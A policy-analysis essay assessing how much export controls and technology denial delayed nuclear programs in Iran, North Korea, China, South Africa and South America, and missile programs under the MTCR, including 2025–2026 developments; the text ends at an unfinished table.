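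The slowdown after 2014 had a different cause, the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran removed many of its centrifuges and limited enrichment to 3.67 percent. Export controls are unlikely to explain the slowdown, because Iran had installed thousands of centrifuges a year while they were in force. The totals also count every centrifuge equally, so they understate Iran's progress if the later ones were better.

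Iran's 19,000 centrifuges complicate Montgomery's argument. He was right in 2005 that Iran had not saved much time. But inspectors had found that the centrifuges at Natanz derived from early Urenco designs, the kind Khan had sold, and Iran went on to install thousands of them. Tacit knowledge comes with practice, so a government that keeps its engineers working for twenty years will eventually have it. Montgomery's advice to target the hub also came too late for Iran, which was already making its own centrifuges when Khan's network collapsed in 2003 and 2004.

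### Sabotage and air strikes

Sabotage, rather than technology denial, could explain any slow period in Iran's program after 2006. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz. Montgomery thinks that knowledge of Khan's centrifuges helped other governments sabotage Iran's.

Sabotage and denial are hard to separate because each makes the other more effective. Suppose a virus breaks 1,000 centrifuges (an invented figure). At 200 a month, Iran would replace them in five months. If shortages of material halved its output, it would need ten. The extra five months require both the virus and the shortage, so assigning them to either one would be arbitrary. The average of nearly 200 a month already reflects any losses from sabotage and shortages, so neither effect can be calculated from it.

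The air strikes did far more damage. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, in a 12-day campaign that the United States joined. The Institute for Science and International Security judged that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges. Iran International, reporting the same analysis, said the strikes had also badly damaged Iran's ability to make new centrifuges and the gas to feed them. In *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the Arms Control Association notes that Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped because of the damage.

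Iran would need about nine years to replace 22,000 centrifuges at 200 a month, but it needs far fewer to make a bomb. Before the strikes it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is most of the way to weapons grade, and the Arms Control Association thinks this stockpile probably survived. But Iran has to rebuild the factories as well as the machines, and it will be buying equipment again under much tighter controls than in the 1980s. Denial could therefore matter more to Iran now than at any time since it learned to make centrifuges. Any such effect would depend on the strikes, so it wouldn't be evidence that controls had worked before them.

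### Where Iran stood in November 2026

Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the program remains. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities. Heavy fighting wound down in April, but talks on limiting the program never got going, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Shafaq News, citing Reuters, reported that in June, after three months of war, the IAEA's overall assessment had barely changed. The agency warned that the uranium it could not verify would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

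In its report of 13 November 2026 the IAEA again said that it could not verify the 440.9 kilograms, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this material. It said this because it lacked access, not because it had found that Iran was building a bomb, which Iran denies wanting. The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. They still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

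Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026. That month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

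Iran has no known bomb more than 40 years after starting, but little of that time can be attributed to technology denial. By June 2025 it had done the slowest part of the work, so building a bomb depended mainly on a political decision. Strikes have since set back its enrichment capacity, but without inspections nobody can say by how many years.

### North Korea's plutonium

Hymans dates the start of North Korea's weapons project to 1980. The country extracted its first bomb material, plutonium, from the spent fuel of its own reactor and used it in its first nuclear test in October 2006. The project therefore took 26 years, or 29 if, like Hymans, one counts the second test, in 2009, as its first success.

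Khan can't have shortened North Korea's path to its first nuclear test, in 2006, by much, because he sold centrifuge technology for enriching uranium and the test used plutonium. His major shipments also began only in the late 1990s. Extending Kroenig's data to 2006 would therefore mean counting the bomb as a result of foreign help, even though North Korea made it by a different route.

Negotiation is the clearest cause of delay. Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea suspended its reactor and related work. The deal broke down after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. The freeze lasted about eight of the 26 years, but the program did not lose all of that time. North Korea had separated some plutonium before the freeze and may have worked on weapon design during it.

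Denial of goods probably accounts for little of the rest, since North Korea relied on its own reactor and did not need an enrichment plant to fuel it. This estimate deserves moderate confidence at best. If the politics had been different, some government might have sold North Korea a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, as France did with Israel, and North Korea might then have had a bomb in the 1980s or 1990s.

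### North Korea's uranium

North Korea's centrifuge program is the better comparison with Libya. An American official who had seen a CIA report said that North Korea had received a package similar to Libya's. North Korea did much more with it. It based its program on the better of Khan's two centrifuge models and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, according to Montgomery. In September 2025 a South Korean minister said that the North was running four enrichment sites every day, according to AP's report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2025).

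Outsiders were slow to see this. In 2004 China still doubted that North Korea had a uranium program. American officials had noticed an order for aluminium tubes that suited one of Khan's designs, and they later found traces of highly enriched uranium on samples that North Korea gave them. Yet in 2008 Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of a plant had emerged. Montgomery thinks governments could have used the tube order to constrain the program if they had handled it better.

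North Korea fits the idea that hardware is most useful to people who already have the skills. Its engineers had run a reactor and a reprocessing operation before Khan's shipments arrived, while Libya's had done nothing comparable. But if Albright is right that the sales to North Korea had some official backing, its engineers may also have had better access to Pakistani experts than Libya's did, which would explain part of the difference. Either way, the North Korean record counts against Montgomery's stronger claim that the spread of Khan's centrifuges was good for nonproliferation. Libya's program ended and Iran's was exposed, but North Korea gained a second source of bomb material, in buildings harder to find than a reactor.

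Since 2006, UN sanctions have restricted North Korea's nuclear imports. They may have raised its costs and slowed its building, but customs officers cannot seize the parts it makes at home, and it still went from no visible enrichment plant in 2008 to four reported sites in 2025.

North Korea took about 13 years from Khan's first shipments to the plant it revealed in 2010, while Pakistan took eight to eleven years from Khan's return to enough material for a bomb. By that comparison, denial delayed North Korea's uranium route by at most about five years. Confidence in this estimate is low because the plant may have been working before anyone saw it and North Korea may have put its plutonium first. Any delay on the uranium route limited the size of North Korea's arsenal but did not delay its first bomb.

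## Switching to another route when one is closed

North Korea could lose time on enrichment without delaying its first bomb because it already had plutonium. Other programs have also avoided delay through path substitution, which means turning to another technology, material or supplier when one is closed off. A government can do this at four levels.

| What the government changes | Example |
|---|---|
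| Route to fissile material | Pakistan relied on centrifuges after losing its French reprocessing plant |
| Technology on the same route | Iraq turned from diffusion to centrifuges |
| Material or part | Pakistan copied the inverters that Britain had stopped selling |
| Supplier | Iran bought from the Khan network |

A program may be able to find another supplier in only a few months by paying more, although the new supplier can be a bad one, as Iran's worn-out parts show. Switching to another route takes much longer because the program has to build different plants and find people who can run them.

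### How much time a switch costs

Suppose a route to a bomb needs eight years and suppliers close it after three. The government has a fallback that needs seven years (all these figures are invented). The delay is

delay = (year the fallback starts) + (years it needs) − (year the first route would have finished)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Fallback starts | Bomb ready | Delay |
|---|---|---|
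| Year 1 | Year 8 | None |
| Year 2 | Year 9 | 1 year |
| Year 3, when the first route closes | Year 10 | 2 years |
| Year 5, after two years of trying to save the first route | Year 12 | 4 years |

The delay also depends on how much finished work carries over to the new route. Weapon design, for example, continues regardless of which plant makes the material. If the fallback route takes seven years but the program has already done two years of that work, a government that switches in year three finishes in year eight, with no delay.

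Starting a fallback early protects a program if suppliers close its main route, but it can also slow that route by taking engineers from it. If the main route then takes nine years instead of eight, and suppliers never close it, the fallback has delayed the program by a year.

### A model of a whole program

Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, modelled the making of a first small batch of uranium weapons as one industrial project, from refining the ore to final assembly. They estimated the time, labour, energy and money each task would take, both at a normal pace and at a faster, more expensive one. In their model, the builder could choose to enrich uranium by diffusion, centrifuges or an aerodynamic method, which separates the isotopes in a fast-moving stream of gas.

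According to Sagan's summary of their results, the project has 196 tasks and takes about 338 weeks (six and a half years) at a normal pace or 260 weeks (five years) at a faster one. A state that already has a prototype enrichment plant would still need about 216 weeks.

Brown et al. then asked where interference, such as embargoes, sabotage and military strikes, would delay the project most if the builder could see it and adapt. They calculated that the three enrichment technologies take almost the same time when the builder spends freely, between 192 and 196 weeks. Centrifuges cost about $108 million, the aerodynamic method $258 million and diffusion $318 million. A rich builder who lost access only to centrifuges would therefore spend more but finish at almost the same time.

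Interference with the right tasks is much harder to escape. The researchers looked for the two tasks whose disruption would do the most damage.

| Situation | Weeks to finish | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 260 | – |
| Two tasks delayed, builder adapts | 348 | 88 |
| Two tasks delayed, builder does not notice | 356 | 96 |

The builder recovers only eight of the 96 weeks by changing technology and moving his money around, because all three technologies depend on the same vulnerable step. The suppliers' best target is therefore something that every alternative needs.

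More money doesn't help the builder much either. In a version with fixed budgets, an extra $100 million saved about ten weeks. A builder who bought highly enriched uranium would still need 208 weeks, because preparing to use it would take about 140 of them.

The 88-week figure depends on how long the researchers assumed each disruption would last, so it is not a forecast, though they call those assumptions modest. They also assumed that all the interference happens before the project begins, which makes switching easier than it usually is because the builder never has to abandon a half-finished plant. Other assumptions make switching harder. The builder has no plutonium route, which would share fewer steps with the other three. His opponent also knows the whole project in detail and picks the best targets, whereas export officials in the 1970s often didn't know what a program was waiting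 for.

Sagan objects that the estimates rest on American experience. They assume a competent organisation, which would make them too short for many countries, and the careful testing of American weapons designers, which would make them too long for a government in a hurry. China's program partly supports the second objection. In the model, going from uranium to a weapon takes about 68 weeks, while China took 39 weeks from its first weapons-grade uranium to its first test. The comparison is rough, because China tested a device and the model's estimate is for weapons ready for use.

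### China after 1960

China is the best example of a program that lost its supplier partway through and had to find substitutes for several things at once. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang 2017) reports that the government at first prioritized plutonium over uranium because an enrichment plant would need so much money and electricity. In 1956, however, the Soviet Union agreed to supply one, using diffusion equipment it had just retired. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012) reports that a further agreement in September 1958 scheduled the nuclear projects for completion in 1959 or 1960. The Soviet Union had also promised the uranium hexafluoride gas needed to start the enrichment plant.

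In June 1959 the Soviet Union declined to send China the model atomic bomb it had promised. A year later it refused to provide the technology for making uranium hexafluoride, and in August 1960 it withdrew all its experts.

China's nuclear ministry expected the Soviet experts to leave, so in late 1959 it sped up work on the enrichment plant at Lanzhou to learn as much as possible from them first. Work on the plutonium reactor was much less far along, so the ministry suspended it and gave Lanzhou priority. Chinese engineers finished installing the Soviet equipment at Lanzhou by November 1962. Others built a small facility near Beijing that had made the first 18.5 tons of uranium hexafluoride by October 1963. Lanzhou began producing weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

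China was three to four years behind the Soviet schedule. But the plant was already late when the experts left, since workers had installed the first enrichment equipment only in the last days of 1959. If Soviet help had let them finish the installation at the end of 1961, and they had then taken the same 14 months to reach weapons-grade uranium as they did without that help, China would have had its uranium early in 1963, about a year sooner. One to three years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay. Hymans emphasises that China beat its own target, but with Soviet help it might have beaten the target by more.

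Favouring Lanzhou also delayed the plutonium program. The reactor did not start up until October 1966 and reached its design power only in 1975. Had China kept to its original preference for plutonium, its first bomb would probably have come later than 1964, but not as late as the reactor's actual schedule implies, because the ministry would not have held the reactor back.

Shen and Xia conclude that the loss of Soviet aid set China back significantly but came far too late to stop it. A former Chinese vice minister recalled more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in his ministry, though Russian sources put the number at 640. These specialists had chosen sites, designed plants and trained staff. Moscow did hold some things back, including the technology of the diffusion membranes, but China already had the equipment, and its engineers could make the gas they lacked. If Moscow had withdrawn in 1957,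 before construction began, they would have had to design and build a diffusion plant alone, and the delay would surely have been longer.

### South Africa's own process

South Africa also had a foreign supplier, the United States. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1957, and South Africa received a research reactor, Safari-1. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), the United States sent 33 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to fuel it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. South Africa later refused to sign the NPT. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of the country's program, describes how the fuel supply became a source of American leverage.

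That leverage was weaker than it looked, because South Africa had already started building a substitute. Construction of its pilot enrichment plant began in 1971, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), and the plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978, according to the Nuclear Museum. Some of South Africa's uranium later replaced the American fuel for Safari-1, and the rest was available for weapons.

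South Africa's early start also explains much of its speed. In Hymans's chart, South Africa took five years to get from a decision in 1974 to a weapon, the fastest of the later projects. The date of that decision is disputed, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. International inspectors accepted 1974, a former head of the state nuclear corporation said 1977, and officials of the state arms manufacturer said 1978. Construction of the enrichment plant began in 1971, at least three years before any of these dates. If the government had started building it in 1974 and taken the same seven years, the plant would have produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1981 instead of 1978.

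A supplier who refused South Africa enriched uranium in the mid-1970s would thus have delayed its bomb little, if at all. But South Africa's aerodynamic enrichment process was slow to develop. Zentner, Coles and Talbert (2005), in *Nuclear Proliferation Technology Trends Analysis*, a study for the US Department of Energy, counted only one country that had succeeded with aerodynamic enrichment, almost certainly South Africa, and put the time to significant production at 18 years. South Africa also had its own uranium and clandestine foreign help. A country without these advantages could not have relied on getting the same result.

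### Argentina and Brazil

For much of the 1970s and 1980s, a buyer refused by one supplier could often turn to another. Canada and the United States insisted on full-scope safeguards, but most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked for less. Argentina and Brazil, then outside the NPT, took advantage of this by giving lucrative contracts to the less demanding suppliers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*. The strict suppliers lost both the sales and the inspections they had demanded, and their refusals probably delayed the buyers very little.

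Both countries also worked on enrichment at home, Argentina at its own plant and Brazil in a program parallel to its safeguarded one. These efforts may not have been responses to foreign refusals. South Africa's case suggests that a government may want its own plant whether or not anyone refuses to sell to it. The test is whether the government had been content to import and started work on the plant after a refusal.

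Neither case allows an estimate of how long denial delayed a bomb. Hymans doubts that Argentina had a weapons project at all, and Brazil gave up without building a weapon, even though West Germany was a willing supplier. Finding another supplier kept the technology coming, but Brazil still had to make it work and to want a weapon.

After the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on dual-use controls in 1992, changing supplier was harder but still possible, because some suppliers remained outside the common rules or paid little attention to them. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, names Russia, China and North Korea as the most important "secondary" suppliers and thinks traditional controls hardly affect them, although controls may sometimes slow a buyer down or raise its costs.

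### Testing this across all programs

In these cases, switching routes cancelled all or most of the delay when the substitute was already under way or could reuse finished work. It helped little when the substitute needed the same refused goods or the same scarce engineers. Four countries are too few to show how often each situation arises. The study by Zentner and colleagues covers many more countries, and Sagan reproduces its counts of how many were interested in each method and how many used it to produce more than a few grams of material.

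| Method | Countries interested | Countries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 |
| Centrifuges | 18 | 7 |
| Lasers | 14 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic separation | 11 | 1 |
| Diffusion | 6 | 5 |
| Aerodynamic separation | 3 | 1 |
| Chemical separation | 3 | 0 |

About two thirds of the countries interested in reprocessing succeeded, compared with 14 of 55 attempts at enrichment. This comparison may overstate how much more likely a government is to fail when pushed from plutonium to uranium, because the 55 attempts count some countries several times. A country that tried four methods and succeeded with one counts as one success and three failures, although it got its material. Successful switching between methods would therefore produce a low success rate per attempt.

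The study's averages would also give a rough estimate of the delay caused by a forced switch. Countries took 10 years on average to produce significant amounts of fissile material by reprocessing and 14 with centrifuges. A government that lost its reprocessing plant after five years and then switched to centrifuges would finish nine years late (5 + 14 − 10). Sagan rightly distrusts such averages because they mix rich and poor countries and don't account for export controls tightening over time.

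A better dataset would list, for every program, when each method was started and dropped, what the government was refused, and whether the same engineers moved to the next method. Researchers could then compare how refusals affected programs that already had a fallback running and programs that didn't. They would have to account for the possibility that well-run programs are more likely to have a fallback, which is probably true, and would be faster anyway. Refusals that came without warning would be the most useful evidence. China's case is imperfect in this respect because its ministry had more than a year to prepare.

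Evidence of this kind can take decades to appear. The Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026) describes a new history by Hui Zhang that revises the standard account of China's early program. Zhang's book draws on personal narratives that Chinese weapons scientists and engineers began publishing in the 1990s, some thirty years after the first test. Similar accounts from Pakistan or Iran might show when each fallback route began.

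## Missile programs

Missile programs have usually replaced lost suppliers more easily than nuclear programs have. When seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, about a dozen countries already had Soviet Scud missiles, and neither the Soviet Union nor China was a member. Yet several governments gave up long-range missiles over the next few years, which raises the question of how much the controls contributed.

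### What members refuse to sell

The MTCR's control list has two categories. Category I covers rockets and drones above the 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre threshold, the factories that make them, and main subsystems such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Members almost always refuse to export these, whatever the buyer wants them for. Category II covers propellants, materials, instruments and other goods that also have ordinary uses, and each government decides on those sales case by case. A "no undercut" policy commits members to refuse what another member has refused.

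CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* reproduces part of Richard Speier's history of the negotiations, which traces the regime's payload and range thresholds to a Pentagon working group in June 1983. A staff member at a nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact region where such missiles might appear. A launcher placed well behind the front line there would need a range of about 300 kilometres to reach targets well beyond it. The group expected that refusing to sell whole missiles and factories would force a government into the difficult task of assembling its missiles from "smaller bits and pieces."

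The threshold applies to what a missile could do, not to its advertised performance. A hypothetical missile that carries 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres might fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram load, which would put it in Category I. The United States and China argued over this rule after China supplied Pakistan with the M-11, which had a stated range of 280 kilometres. According to Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, China accepted the American interpretation in 1994.

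### Why missiles are harder to deny

A missile that flies half the intended distance can still hit a city, whereas half the uranium needed for a bomb is no use as a weapon. A government can therefore start with a crude missile, use it or sell it, and improve it in steps. An early nuclear missile does not have to be accurate either. The Pentagon group estimated that one aimed at a spread-out city could miss by almost 10 kilometres before the error greatly reduced the damage.

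The founders also did little to restrict the most common missile, the Scud. Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012) explains that the negotiators had given up on stopping Scuds and wrote the rules to avoid confronting them. CSIS describes the Scud as the only widespread ballistic missile above the threshold in 1987, while Bowen gives the Scud-B a range of 280 kilometres, just below it. Both may be right, since a Scud with a lighter warhead flies farther.

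Space launchers complicate missile controls because the technology for putting a satellite into orbit is almost identical to the technology for a long-range missile. American negotiators needed about 18 months to persuade the other six governments to control both. US intelligence judged in 1995 that converting a finished launcher into an intercontinental missile would be about as hard as developing the missile at home. A missile, for example, needs heat shielding so that its warhead survives re-entry into the atmosphere, and a satellite launcher doesn't. But engineers can carry skills and parts from one program to the other, as Brazil's did when they used civilian rocketry to develop military missiles. A RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon concluded that no safeguards could prevent this. Missile controls therefore have no equivalent of the inspections that give reactor suppliers some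 confidence about how their reactors will be used.

### The end of Condor II

Condor II is the strongest evidence in the regime's favour. Argentina began developing a short-range missile, Condor I, in 1979 with help from the West German firm MBB. After Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, its air force wanted a successor that could carry 500 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres and reach the islands from the mainland. Egypt and Iraq joined the project, and NTI reports that more than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms contributed. Argentina had a production plant by 1986 and had built five prototypes by 1990, but it never flew one.

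| Partner | Contribution | When it left | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Over three quarters of the money, more than $3 billion | Late 1988 or 1989 | Slow deliveries, suspicion of its partners, strained finances |
| Egypt | Procurement, using its ties with Washington | 1989 | American arrest of a smuggler |
| Argentina | Development, testing, European contacts | 1990 | American pressure, economic crisis |

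Iraq left first, and export controls were only part of the reason. According to FAS's *Badr-2000* (the missile's Iraqi name), Iraq was unhappy with the pace by early 1988, suspected its partners of pocketing some of its money, and ended its contracts late that year. NTI dates the withdrawal of funding to 1989, when Iraq was short of money after its war with Iran. Export controls contributed to the slow pace because they forced the partners to buy technology covertly.

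American law enforcement did more than the new regime to drive Egypt out of the project. In the summer of 1988 US authorities arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, for conspiring to export missile materials. He later admitted to illegally exporting 436 pounds of a carbon fabric used in rocket nozzles. President Mubarak dismissed his defence minister over the smuggling, and in 1989 Egypt cut its ties with the project. Egypt had an alternative in North Korea. The Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea* reports that in the 1980s Egypt sent North Korea at least two Soviet Scuds to copy, and in return received help making its own.

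That left Argentina with a missile it could not afford. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimates that finishing it without the partners would have cost at least $6.6 billion, at a time when Argentina's inflation had reached 40 percent a month and it was behind on its foreign debt. The missile also still had serious guidance problems. In September 1989 American officials told President Carlos Menem that he risked losing US credits if he did not stop the project. An Argentine newspaper had reported before he took office that he meant to cancel it because he was worried he would have to hand the technology to Libya. The air force resisted, but Menem cancelled the main contractor's deal in August 1990 and had officially ended the program by that November, according to a CIA report that FAS cites. Argentina dismantled the plant and joined the MTCR in 1993, and the United States agreed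 to sell it advanced computers and nuclear technology.

Bowen credits the end of Condor II largely to the embargo by members of the Missile Technology Control Regime and to American diplomatic pressure. The pressure is easier to document than the embargo. In the winter of 1987–88, months after the regime began, it emerged that firms in several member countries were still supplying the project. Firms in Switzerland and Sweden, which had not yet joined, also contributed. When Iraq tried to finish the missile alone in 1989 and 1990, it signed agreements with many of the original contractors and received some more equipment. It built part of the production line but acquired nothing for guidance or launchers, and UN inspectors judged that it had not built a complete missile.

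Even if the embargo had stopped all work from April 1987, it could have delayed the missile by only about three and a half years before Menem ended the program. The actual delay was shorter because the firms kept supplying the program, though American pressure on European firms had begun a few years before the MTCR existed. The controls probably contributed more by raising the price and the risk of exposure until the partners found it easier to leave. If oil money had kept coming in and the United States had not threatened Argentina's credit, the country might well have flown the missile in the early 1990s.

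### Suppliers outside the regime

By January 1993, Bowen reports, North Korea was the only country still prepared to export complete missiles in violation of the rules. This was an achievement for the control regime, since the Soviet Union and China had both sold them in the 1980s. But North Korea had little trade to lose, and sanctions did not change its behaviour. It sold Scuds to Iran and Syria along with the means of making them, and later supplied Iran and Pakistan with versions of the Nodong, a missile with a range of about 1,000 kilometres.

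Pakistan also got help from China, which supplied M-11 missiles in 1992 and 1993. American reports in 1996 alleged that China had provided blueprints and equipment for a factory to make them. In July 1997 Pakistan tested the Hatf III, with a projected range of 600 kilometres, and some observers wondered whether it was a Chinese missile. Refusals by the regime's members can't have delayed Pakistan for long if it could get both missiles and a factory within about ten years of the regime's founding.

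Iran's case is less clear. In 1997 reports emerged that Russian plans and components for a 2,000-kilometre missile had reached Iran, although Russia had joined the MTCR two years before. Karp describes American cables alleging that Iran was still getting Chinese-made graphite parts through North Korea in 2010. One reading is that Iran still depended on imports and tighter controls could have slowed it. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin argues instead that Iran's industry had passed the point where controls could stop it. In his view, imports speed up Iran's program but don't determine whether it succeeds, which would mean that controls could still delay it. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* traces a missile Iran displayed in 2017 to a North Korean design with Soviet origins, so foreign technology was still useful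 to Iran thirty years after the regime began.

North Korea may not have been as independent as it looked either. According to an analysis Karp cites, its Scuds and Nodongs relied on Russian supplies. If that is right, some of what North Korea sold had leaked from Russia, a member state, and better enforcement there could have delayed three programs.

The 1995 intelligence estimate predicted, partly because of the MTCR, that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to reach the contiguous United States in the next 15 years. An outside panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, thought the estimate had placed "too much of a burden" on the MTCR, which is voluntary. The forecast seems to have held, as North Korea had tested rockets of potentially intercontinental range by 2012 but without success. This is weak evidence that the controls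 worked, because North Korea was poor and had few chances to test, and such missiles are difficult to build anyway.

### Refusals to civilian rocket programs

India's space agency wanted cryogenic engines, which burn propellants kept extremely cold and can lift heavier satellites. The United States had persuaded France not to sell rocket engine technology to India, so India turned to the Soviet Union. In November 1990 the Soviet space agency agreed to supply engines and the technology for producing them. The United States imposed sanctions on both sides and made Russia's access to the satellite launch market and the international space station depend on ending the deal. In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver the engines but not the production technology.

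The refusal was only partial. India still received engines it could fly and study, and Bowen cites reports that Russia kept transferring technology that year until it had completed 60 to 80 percent of what it had promised. Counting the years from 1993 until India flew its own engine would overstate the delay, because its engineers would have needed time to learn the Russian production methods anyway. The refusal may also have done little to slow India's missiles, because propellants that boil away are poorly suited to a weapon that has to be ready at short notice. India had already tested the Agni, with a projected range of 2,500 kilometres, and by 2012 it was developing a version that could fly about 5,000 kilometres.

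India and Israel both began their missile programs before 1987, while Western technology was still easier to get. Bowen thinks India's program would have progressed much further without the embargo, but he does not estimate the delay in years.

Brazil is the clearest example of a program that the regime slowed. Its satellite launcher, the VLS, needed advanced parts, expertise and investment from abroad, and Bowen writes that the embargo brought it to "a virtual standstill." By January 1993 the members had considerably restricted Brazil's access to these imports. In 1995 Brazil joined the regime, kept its launcher and became eligible to import technology for it. The embargo could have delayed the VLS by about two years if it began to hurt in 1993, or by as many as eight if it began to hurt in 1987. The lower end looks more likely, since Brazil reportedly got guidance technology on the black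 market and was also short of money.

South Africa stopped developing its space launcher in about 1993. American officials had argued that it could not compete commercially with proven rockets, and the South African government gave the same reason, along with its wish to join the MTCR. Washington also used this argument with Taiwan and South Korea, and both suspended their launcher projects. Persuasion succeeded in these cases. The owners of a civilian program care about costs, so an honest estimate of them can persuade the owners to end it, but it is less likely to persuade a government that thinks it needs missiles to survive.

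South Korea accepted the longest-lasting limit. In 1979 it agreed to keep its missiles under 180 kilometres in exchange for American components and technology. CSIS says the limit rose to 300 kilometres in 1997, but Bowen describes talks still under way that autumn, and Karp reports that South Korea joined the MTCR in 2001. The original limit therefore lasted between 18 and 22 years. The United States removed the last restrictions in 2021. It had obtained South Korea's restraint by agreeing to sell, as American nuclear fuel suppliers had done with Sweden, and South Korea was an ally under American protection.

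### The statistical evidence

Few researchers have tried to measure the regime's effect across many countries. Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, studied 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 and asked what made a country more likely to procure ballistic missiles. The likelihood rose nonlinearly with the number of neighbours that had them. It also rose with the presence of surface-to-air missiles, because ballistic missiles can get through defences that stop aircraft. Norms arising from the MTCR lowered the likelihood, but not enough to offset the effect of neighbours with ballistic missiles.

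Barkley's result supports the view that the MTCR had some effect, but it doesn't measure delay. He counts a government that buys Scuds as acquiring missiles, even though the regime largely ignored Scuds, and his measure doesn't capture the delay when a government spends ten extra years developing its own. Only about a third of the years he studies fall after the MTCR began. In those years the Cold War ended, Iran and Iraq stopped fighting, and Moscow stopped supplying missiles to its clients. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from the effect of a norm that appeared at the same time.

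Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) uses case studies of programs in Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Pakistan, India, Israel, Egypt, South Korea, Taiwan and elsewhere. He concludes that the regime, security arrangements and American policies of engagement and containment can together halt programs. In *Beyond the MTCR*, he thinks the regime alone may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but can't prevent it from eventually building them. Karp also considers the technology a weakening barrier. He points out that Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine gave up long-range missiles for reasons other than technical impossibility.

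Most newer quantitative work does not test whether controls delay missile programs. *Ballistic Missiles and International Conflict* uses data from 1946 to 2007 and finds that states with ballistic missiles are more likely to start international crises, which is a reason to want delay. *Climbing the Ladder* studies why states acquire more advanced cruise missiles. *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017) comes closer to such a test. It follows the spread of missiles over time, by region and worldwide, and concludes that the regime slowed the spread and kept newcomers to fairly basic types. But the spread would also slow if fewer governments wanted missiles. Karp counts roughly a dozen countries considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s and four in 2012, and he attributes much of the drop to the decline of wars between states.

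### The regime in 2025 and 2026

The MTCR has 35 members and makes decisions by consensus. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, reported that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, had made agreement even harder. The United States has been interpreting the rules more loosely, mostly to sell drones.

| Date | American change |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Treats large drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II |
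| January 2025 | Allows more exports of missiles and space launchers to trusted partners |
| September 2025 | Reviews drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft |

The last change opened the way to selling Saudi Arabia more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that an American official said the purpose was to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China. Further loosening may follow. 72news.ru's *Белый дом сообщил о планах упростить экспорт вооружений союзникам*, a Russian report based on the news agency RIA Novosti, describes a 2026 American defence-industrial strategy that allows for easier missile technology exports to close allies.

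CSIS wants the United States to go much further and presume approval of exports to its closest allies. It argues that refusing to sell drones encouraged Turkey, Israel and South Korea to build their own industries and let China into the market. Ukraine was flying Turkish drones, not American ones, when Russia invaded in 2022. The argument is strong for drones, because a refused buyer now loses little time. It is weaker evidence that the refusals created the rival industries, because those governments had their own reasons to want drones.

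Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, objects to the January 2025 loosening of US missile export controls because he fears other exporters will copy it (Flatoff, *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*, 2025). He argues that if Washington may help a friend's space launcher while opposing its military missiles, Russia or China can do the same for Iran or North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes the drone policy's effects on proliferation as uncertain and cites RAND studies that played down the risk of buyers converting drones into cruise missiles.

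Neither side disputes that countries once targeted by technology denial have become suppliers. Iran has sent missiles to Yemen, and both Iran and North Korea have sent them to Russia. Denial can still slow a newcomer that these countries won't supply, but there are fewer such newcomers than in 1987.

### Which programs lost time

| Kind of program | Examples | Likely effect of denial |
|---|---|---|
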